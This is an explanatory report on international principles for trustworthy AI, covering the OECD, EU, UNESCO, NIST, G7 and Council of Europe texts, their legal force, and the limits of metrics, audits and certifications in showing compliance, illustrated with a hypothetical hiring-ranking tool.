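# International principles for trustworthy AI and how far evaluation can put them into practice

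## What an AI principle is and what it means to evaluate against one

Principles for trustworthy AI are general statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as that it should be fair and safe and that someone should answer for what it does. Governments have agreed on several lists of principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the G7 group of large economies, and an expert group wrote another for the European Union. Most of these lists are non-binding, meaning they carry political commitment but no legal duty or penalty. Companies and researchers have since built evaluation frameworks, which are organised sets of criteria and tests for judging AI. Many describe their frameworks as aligned with one of these lists.

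A hypothetical company sells software that scores job applications and gives recruiters a ranked list. Its website describes the product as "evaluated in line with international principles of trustworthy AI". Real firms make similar claims. HRTech Cube's *iCIMS Certified for Responsible AI by TrustArc* describes a certificate obtained by iCIMS, a maker of recruiting software, that "incorporates principles from" five documents, including the OECD's list and the EU's AI Act.

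The invented company could have written its sentence after an employee filled in a checklist one afternoon, or after an outside firm compared how men and women fared across ten thousand real applications. A recruiter who reads the sentence cannot tell which happened.

### The terms, on one example

"AI should be fair" is a *principle*. Almost everyone agrees with it, but nobody could tell from the words alone whether the ranking tool complies. A *requirement* is a specific condition that the tool can meet or fail, for instance that women who apply reach the shortlist about as often as men do. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) use the word more broadly. They list seven "key requirements", including the avoidance of unfair bias, which is a principle in the sense used here because it leaves open which biases are unfair.

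A *metric* is a number, calculated by a fixed rule, that evaluators take as a sign of how far the tool meets the requirement. A common metric for hiring tools is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups get selected. If 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women reach the shortlist, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. A *pass mark* is the value the metric must reach for the tool to pass. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a hiring-test maker's summary of its yearly bias audit, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of potential bias, so the invented tool would fall short. Somebody chose the figure 0.8 and decided to count at the shortlist rather than, say, at the job offer, since neither choice follows from the word "fair".

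To *operationalise* a principle is to turn it into something people can check, with a stated procedure and a result. *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a condition for using trustworthy AI in practice, and includes in it evaluating how far a system fulfils each criterion. Some principles are easier to operationalise than others. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, sorts them into technical principles such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability, though it notes that the boundaries are often unclear. It says that metrics can help to operationalise the technical and socio-technical principles, but does not say the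 same of the social ones. It is hard to see how a number could show whether anyone is held accountable when an applicant is wrongly rejected.

For accountability, evaluators therefore tend to fall back on a *process check*, which establishes that an organisation has done something, such as keeping records of its training data or naming a person to handle complaints. The expert group behind the EU guidelines published a self-assessment checklist in July 2020 for developers and organisations that use AI. Even a strict process check may reveal nothing about how the tool ranks people.

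A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare AI models. If the ranking tool runs on a large language model, that model will probably have published scores on benchmarks of general knowledge or mathematical reasoning. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the people responsible for the thing examined, except in an "internal" audit, where the examiner works for the same organisation. Audits may use metrics, benchmarks, process checks or other methods. ORCAA (2021), an algorithm-auditing firm, described its audit of HireVue's hiring assessment as an extended conversation that it helped to facilitate and document. The auditors asked stakeholders how the algorithm could fail and what failure would mean for them. These stakeholders included HireVue's own teams and outsiders, among them organisations that represented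 minority and neuro-atypical candidates. Such interviews can reveal harms that no ratio would catch, but they don't produce a figure that a second auditor could recompute.

### What exactly gets assessed

Every evaluation has a unit of assessment, which is the thing being evaluated. For the ranking tool, this could be the language model inside it, the tool as a particular employer uses it, the company that makes it, or the country where it is made and used. Results for one of these do not carry over to the others.

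The same *model*, such as a large language model, can be used in a tool that ranks job applicants, a tutoring app and a customer-service line. Its benchmark scores describe its answers to the benchmark's items, but they don't cover the instructions the ranking tool's maker wrote for it, the data it receives about each applicant or the interface through which a recruiter sees the result. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses mainly on the deployable system, including its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails.

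Even the whole product behaves differently from one customer to the next, so the *system in use* is a separate unit. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the top 20 places on the tool's list go to 14 men and 6 women, while the top 100 go to 52 men and 48 women. An employer who interviews the top 20 gets an impact ratio of 6/14, about 0.43. One who interviews the top 100 gets 48/52, about 0.92. The applicants and the ranking are the same, but only the second employer meets the 0.8 mark. A maker who reports a single ratio for the tool has therefore assumed how far down the list its customers go, whether or not it says so.

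Assessing an *organisation* means looking at how it runs its affairs. *Certified, recognized, trusted* announces that Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI. The certificate gives some reason to think that the company has procedures for finding and handling problems, but it does not show what those procedures found. How well a firm is run also does not determine how good its tools are, since even a well-run firm can release a biased ranking tool.

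An assessment of a *country* is even further removed from individual products, since it concerns laws, regulators and the skills of officials. A country with a strong equality law and a capable regulator will still contain companies that sell biased software, but they are more likely to be caught. Reasoning from a product up to its maker or country is no safer, because one fair product proves little about the company that made it and nothing about the state.

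People can also overstretch a result by applying it to other products of the same kind. ORCAA had examined one pre-built HireVue assessment, for candidates early in their careers. HireVue's announcement, *Industry leadership*, quoted a conclusion about its assessments in general, that "the HireVue assessments" "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), three technology and business outlets then published articles accusing HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. The company answered that it had made the report public, that its press release had named the specific scenario, and that ORCAA itself had asked to concentrate on a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. Concentrating on one use case is a sensible way to run an audit, but it is a narrow basis for a claim about a whole product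 line, even when the company publishes the details.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The invented company advertises "trustworthy" AI, which is easy to confuse with "trusted" AI. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which one party gives to another or withholds, from the other party's trustworthiness, which depends on its honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. It shows that someone can be trusted without being trustworthy through the example of Zholia Alemi, whose patients very likely trusted her during the more than 20 years she practised as a psychiatrist without any medical qualification.

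Trust is easier to measure than trustworthiness, partly because, as O'Neill points out, the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. The poll measured attitudes, so it gives no evidence about whether a particular doctor deserves belief. Similarly, a survey in which nine out of ten recruiters trust the ranking tool would be useful for marketing it but would give an applicant almost no evidence that it deserves trust. In her TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust a stupid aim and argues instead for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else.

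For O'Neill, audit matters because it can provide indirect evidence for that judgement. It should give those under scrutiny a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whom to believe. She thinks many systems of accountability fail at one or both. Schools that must answer for exam results distort their teaching to produce them, and patients sign consent forms they cannot understand. A long technical audit of the ranking tool could likewise be useful to its engineers but unreadable to the person it rejected. An audit also does not automatically give companies a reason to behave well. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which looks at early public audits of hiring tools, concludes that auditing will not produce accountability without standards and regulators to enforce them.

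Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On what he calls the rational account, trust is a prediction from past performance, so AI can be trusted. On the two accounts he takes seriously, the trusted party must either act out of goodwill or be under an obligation and open to blame, and AI has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but would be right not to trust him. Broken trust is a betrayal, whereas the failure of something merely relied on, such as a lift, warrants only disappointment. Ryan's argument depends on the claim that prediction alone never amounts to trust, and a reader who rejects that claim will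 see no obstacle to trusting machines.

Ryan also worries that, in practice, calling the machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that the decision came from a certified trustworthy system and give no further explanation. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

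The usual reply is that the term covers more than the machine. Ryan himself reports that the EU expert group applies it to all the actors and processes around a system, including designers and organisations. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Ryan does not object to trusting suppliers, so the dispute is only about the technology itself. A few philosophers argue that the machine itself can be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an artefact's functions give it obligations of a sort. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports their view but expresses doubt that a tool can have obligations in any sense that would provide a basis for trust.

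*Update Opacity* (2026) notes that the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness in AI as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and counts reliability as one property among several. Under this definition, a hiring tool that consistently ranks women lower could be reliable without being trustworthy. The definition does not specify whose expectations count, and a recruiter who wants a shortlist quickly expects something different from an applicant who wants fair consideration.

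The reply to Ryan seems good enough to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" in use, but it makes evaluation harder. If the phrase covers the people and processes around the tool, then testing the tool alone cannot justify the label. The company would also have to show, for example, that it tells customers about known faults and corrects them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" broadly but still finds the objection valuable because it draws attention to the humans behind the machine, who may or may not deserve trust themselves.

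### What "aligned with" can mean

"In line with" and "aligned with" can express claims of very different strength. At their weakest, they mean only that a company's evaluation report uses the same headings as the international text, such as Fairness, Transparency and Accountability, whatever the report says under them.

Alignment can also mean coverage, where the evaluation includes some check for each requirement in the text. Achieving this takes work and exposes gaps. Raza and colleagues assess systems on eight dimensions, from capability and safety to human oversight, and map their framework to the EU's AI Act and to international standards. They convert each native score to a band from 0 to 4, and where they have no suitable instrument for a type of system, they mark the dimension "not applicable" instead of scoring it zero. If a system takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more, its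 safety band drops to 0 whatever its other safety results. These features make the framework easy to inspect. But mapping it to a legal text does not establish that 20% is the right threshold, or that a system in band 4 is safe where people use it. Raza and colleagues call empirical validation across real settings an essential next step.

A buyer or an applicant would care about a stronger claim than coverage, namely that a good result is evidence that the principle holds. One way to examine this claim is to ask whether the result would have been different if the tool were unfair. A checklist on which the company ticks "we have considered bias" would look the same for a fair tool and a biased one. An impact ratio of 0.95 across last year's applicants at three employers would probably have been lower if the tool had put women at a disadvantage, so it counts as evidence. But it is evidence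 only for those employers, at the point on the list where they stopped reading, and for one meaning of "fair".

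## The main international texts and the force each one has

A company that advertises alignment with "international principles" could mean any of half a dozen texts, which differ greatly in what they require. Most are non-binding, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has written a treaty, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. The EU's AI Act is binding law, though its main duties for hiring software don't start until December 2027. Where there is any follow-up on the non-binding texts, it mostly involves asking governments what policies they have or asking companies how they manage risk. No international body checks whether a particular product meets the principles.

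### The OECD Recommendation and the index built on it

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times. A month later, G20 leaders, including those of non-OECD countries such as China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it.

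The first part of the Recommendation contains five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They apply to all "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in a system's life, so both the maker of the hiring tool and the employer who uses it should follow them. The second part makes five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure and data, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. OECD documents often call all ten "the OECD AI Principles", so a statement that a country is implementing them may be about research funding and have little to do with fairness.

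OECD decisions legally bind member states, but recommendations carry only an expectation that governments will "do their best" to implement them. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, defends this non-binding status because it lets governments adapt the principles to their own circumstances at a manageable pace. That is an advantage when countries differ so much, but it also makes failure hard to identify, since a government that has done very little can say it is still adapting.

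The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, mainly to make clear that it includes systems that generate content. The EU and the Council of Europe adopted the new definition, which may be the Recommendation's most concrete effect on law so far. The May 2024 revision added misinformation and disinformation, environmental sustainability, and risks from misuse or unintended use. It also added a recommendation for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves badly, and it spelled out what information AI actors should give. Traceability and risk management moved under accountability, where AI actors are now expected to manage risk systematically at every phase of a system's life. An evaluation framework that took its accountability heading from the 2019 version could miss this change.

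Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the Recommendation. In December 2023 it had 46 adherents, made up of the 38 OECD members and eight other countries (OECD, 2024). The figure of 47 in *Evolving with innovation* includes the EU. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) lists ten non-member adherents as of June 2025, which brings the total to 48 countries, or 49 jurisdictions with the EU.

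The OECD relies mainly on governments' own reports to track how they follow the Recommendation. Twice a year it invites national contact points to describe their AI policies in a structured survey, and it publishes the answers in a database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. In its five-year review, the OECD concluded from this that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. The figures are better evidence of activity than of results, because a strategy is only a plan, and the OECD noted in the same review that few governments had arrangements to monitor and evaluate theirs. The next review is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and after that the OECD has to report only once every ten years.

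In February 2026 the OECD published a more systematic tool, the OECD.AI Index, which scores its member countries. The index uses 28 indicators, grouped under the five recommendations to governments (OECD, 2026). To combine them, the OECD has to fill in missing values, put indicators with different units on a common scale, and decide how much to weight each one.

The choice of weights can change which country ranks higher. In an invented example, country A scores 90 out of 100 on research investment and 40 on its policy environment, while country B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If the policy environment counts double, B leads by about 63 to 57.

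The OECD says that the index "is not intended as a country ranking" and that it does not measure implementation in absolute terms. It also advises care when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. The five components follow the policy recommendations, and none corresponds to the principles of fairness, transparency, safety or accountability, so a high score is evidence, at most, that a government has built up research, skills and institutions.

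### From the EU's guidelines to the AI Act

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019, a few weeks before the OECD text. The European Commission appointed the 52 experts who wrote them, but the group worked independently and had no power to make law. The guidelines address everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, as well as the people it affects. Their seven requirements cover people's ability to oversee AI and make their own decisions; robustness and safety; privacy and the handling of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; and accountability. The only follow-up is a self-assessment checklist published in 2020, and organisations that fill it in need not show anyone their answers.

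In 2023 the European Parliament tried to give the guidelines more weight. Its draft of the AI Act included an article that would have applied general principles, closely based on the seven requirements, to all AI systems. The final Act of 2024 puts the seven principles in Recital 27 instead. Recitals are paragraphs of the preamble. Courts can use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 27 describes the principles as non-binding and encourages people to use them when they design AI models or draft voluntary codes of conduct.

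The Act's articles address several of the same concerns through binding duties, but mainly for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists software that filters job applications as one such system. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the Act's duties, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies in each case.

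These high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late. According to National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems, 2 December 2027, covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

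Other parts of the timetable are unchanged. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first bans |
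| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material; duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
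| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026 the invented company can sell its ranking tool in the EU without meeting the high-risk requirements, which will not apply to it for another year. But EU rules on discrimination and personal data already apply to hiring, with or without AI, and since February 2025 the Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work.

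The language model inside the tool is a different case, because providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose, according to the law firm Arendt. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and it includes commitments to evaluate models for severe harms.

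A provider can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The Code therefore has more force than its voluntary status suggests. A signatory that abandons its commitments loses a recognised way to show that it complies with a law that carries fines.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessment

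The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest membership behind it. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021, working from a draft by 24 experts. It is addressed mainly to governments but also gives guidance to companies and everyone else involved with AI. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

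The Recommendation begins with four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
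- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- adaptive governance that involves many stakeholders

Like the OECD text, the UNESCO recommendation is non-binding, but UNESCO's members must report periodically on what, if anything, they have done about its recommendations.

UNESCO published a Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments get started. A national team works through a long questionnaire with UNESCO's support and consults officials, companies, researchers and civil society. The questions cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Some are factual, such as whether the country has a data protection law or how many people are online, and others require judgement. The result is a country report that describes gaps and recommends how the government should address them.

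*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey of national policies by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists many countries' use of this methodology among the key developments of 2024 and treats it as a sign of progress on the Recommendation. That seems partly fair, because a government that has looked for its own gaps is better placed to close them. But completing a readiness assessment does not make a country ready. A country with no data protection law and no regulator can complete one too, and if its team is honest, the report will be a long list of failings. For a single project, such as a ministry's purchase of hiring software, UNESCO offers a separate tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment.

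### Voluntary texts for companies: the G7 code and the NIST framework

The G7 governments set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October that year, their leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that turns the principles into eleven actions. Both are for "Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems", according to the titles in JD Supra's *AI Watch*. They are therefore aimed at the company that trained the language model inside the hiring tool, and less clearly at the company that built the tool around it.

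Under the code, these developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, and watch for misuse and incidents. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about risks, and disclose their governance policies. The remaining actions concern security, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on major global problems, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Under the first action, the code recommends testing by the company and by independent outsiders, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It sets no pass mark, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Companies report on their own practices, and the OECD publishes the reports. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD post, introduces the reporting framework, which is now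 in its second version.

The AI Risk Management Framework is a national text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that works on measurement, published it in January 2023 after Congress told it to develop one. It is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST expects trustworthy AI to have seven characteristics: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; results that people can explain and interpret; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Most of the document describes how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage AI risks.

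NIST does not check whether anyone follows the framework. Some of the framework's influence comes from rules made by others. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's companion document on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. In 2023, Singapore worked with NIST to map its own testing framework, AI Verify, to NIST's framework so that companies could use the same work for both.

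The content of the NIST framework may change. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an earlier revision that would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as part of a dispute over what counts as bias. A company that claims alignment with the framework should therefore state which version it means. Most mappings to other frameworks so far refer to the 2023 text.

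### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. This description does not mean that the treaty already binds anyone, although some websites say that it is in force.

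The Council of Europe's convention on AI was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* then listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. CAIDP gives a total of 41 endorsing countries, probably because it counts the EU's 27 members individually. A signature shows that a government supports the treaty and intends to consider ratifying it. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, three of them member states. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 15 January 2027 would bring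 it into force on 1 May.

The treaty places duties on states. Each party must have laws or other measures that give effect to the treaty's principles (Council of Europe, 2024). These are human dignity and individual autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability and responsibility; equality and non-discrimination; privacy and data protection; reliability; and safe innovation. Where an AI system may significantly affect people's human rights, parties must also make sure that those people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority.

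The treaty fully covers public bodies and companies that act for them. For other private companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. If Norway and Ukraine both ratify on these terms, a private employer in Oslo that uses the ranking tool will come under the treaty's principles, while one in Kyiv will come under whatever measures Ukraine takes. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

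The treaty is more specific about evaluation than the OECD or UNESCO texts. Parties must have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, and these must include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing before first use and after significant modification, though only "where appropriate". Each state can decide when testing is appropriate and what kind is sufficient, so two parties could comply fully and still set quite different requirements for the same product.

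Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must also have an independent national body that oversees compliance. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone. In practice, the treaty's strength will depend on national laws and on how much money and expertise governments give the bodies that enforce them.

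### What the newer declarations ask of evaluation

Since 2023 governments have issued a stream of further declarations. Few add new principles, but several ask for better ways of testing AI.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution drafted by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encourages countries to evaluate and test systems before use, with methods that work across borders. A second resolution, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted in July 2024, is mainly about helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may well improve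 what governments know about evaluation, but it has no mandate to certify or inspect systems.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. In July 2025, China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were both among the dozens of countries that endorsed a non-binding declaration. AI companies at the summit also made voluntary commitments, including one to strengthen evaluation in more languages and local contexts. This matters because a model tested mostly in English may behave differently with a job application in Hindi.

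The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, contains the most detailed requests on evaluation. The heads of state or government of nine countries signed it on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did the chief executives of nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The signatories do not include the United States, China, India, the EU, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

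The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and for managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that people can compare results across laboratories, which is difficult while each laboratory reports in its own way. They also agreed to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results, and called for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

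In the declaration, developers commit to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that gives outsiders little access now could continue to do so and still claim to honour the declaration. The text has no deadlines, no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

The declaration also covers a narrower subject than the older principle sets. It concentrates on dangerous misuse, for example in cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. It does not mention fairness, discrimination or privacy. Even if a developer published every evaluation that the Paris signatories have in mind, a recruiter would still not know whether a tool built on that developer's model disadvantages women.

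The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Force | Addressee | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2023 and 2024) | Non-binding | Governments and all AI actors | Government survey twice a year; periodic review; OECD.AI Index for member countries |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Non-binding; restated in Recital 27 of the AI Act | Everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI | Voluntary self-assessment |
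| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Non-binding | Mainly governments | Periodic national reports; readiness assessment |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary; some laws refer to NIST's guidance | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | None by NIST |
| G7 principles and code (2023) | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI | Companies' own public reports |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Binding law, applied in stages | Mainly providers and deployers of AI | EU and national authorities; fines |
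| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Providers of general-purpose models | Commission oversight under the AI Act |
| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force | States | Reports to a conference of the parties; independent national oversight |
| UN resolutions (2024 and 2025) | Non-binding | Mainly UN member states | Yearly scientific report; Global Dialogue |
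| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Non-binding | Mainly governments | No formal procedure |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Non-binding | Endorsing governments and organisations | No formal procedure |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Non-binding | Nine states and nine companies | Planned publication of evaluation findings; no procedure for checking compliance |

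## Where the texts agree and where the same word means different things

The OECD, the EU's expert group, UNESCO and NIST all ask for AI that is fair, safe and transparent, protects privacy, and has someone accountable for it. Researchers who compared hundreds of other documents found the same few words in most of them. But people who agree on a word may mean different things by it, and since 2025 the US government has openly disputed what "bias" means. Anyone who builds an evaluation on these principles has to choose which meanings to use.

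### Counting the shared words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the best-known count. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, coded the contents by hand and grouped the codes under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Each of the other six principles appeared in fewer than half of the documents.

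*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) sorts the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. The remaining themes were professional responsibility, human control of technology and the promotion of human values. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) identifies 17 principles across 200 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 165 documents, followed by reliability and safety (156), fairness (151), privacy (137) and accountability (136).

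Much the same five principles rank highest in all three counts, which is good evidence that most authors were thinking about these subjects. The evidence is weaker than three independent studies would give, because the samples overlap. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) compared the collections behind earlier studies and found that Jobin's and Fjeld's shared 20 documents, more than half of Fjeld's sample.

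The results also depend heavily on the counting method. Gornet and her co-authors analysed 436 documents with software and found "fair" or "fairness" in 72% of them. When they filtered the same documents using the keywords from Jobin's study, only 78 (18%) matched justice and fairness. Jobin's team had read its own sample by hand and found the principle in 81% of documents.

A count also doesn't show what each document recommends. Jobin and colleagues put equality, accessibility, diversity, redress and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness". Two documents would both add to that total even if one recommended only an appeals procedure and the other only cheaper access to AI. The count doesn't show how many separate bodies hold a view either, because the 84 documents include two each from IBM, Microsoft and Intel, three reports from the AI Now Institute, and two versions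 of the same guidance from the engineers' association IEEE.

Rich countries dominate the samples. Of Jobin's 84 documents, 20 came from issuers in the United States and 14 from British issuers, while African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. Language explains part of this. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Jobin's team accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. In the sample of 200, about two thirds came from North America and Western Europe, and fewer than one in twenty from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. Gornet's team accepted only English texts listed in an earlier study, so its sample has that study's gaps too.

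These samples could therefore have made a Western consensus look global. The best evidence against that is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which 193 states adopted. It includes all five common principles and several that the Western lists leave out.

### Four lists side by side

In the table below, the first five subjects are on all four lists. The other five are on only some.

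| Subject | OECD | EU expert group | UNESCO | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Principle, with explainability | Requirement | Principle, with explainability | Characteristic, with accountability; explainability separate |
| Fairness | Part of the human rights principle | Requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Principle, with non-discrimination | Characteristic, "with harmful bias managed" |
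| Accountability | Principle | Requirement | Principle, with responsibility | Characteristic, with transparency |
| Safety | Principle, with robustness and security | Requirement, with robustness | Principle, with security | Characteristic; security separate |
| Privacy | Part of the human rights principle | Requirement, with data governance | Principle, with data protection | Characteristic |
| Human oversight | Part of the human rights principle | Requirement, with human agency | Principle | Not on the list |
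| Environment | Part of the well-being principle | Requirement, with societal well-being | Part of the sustainability principle; also a value | Not on the list |
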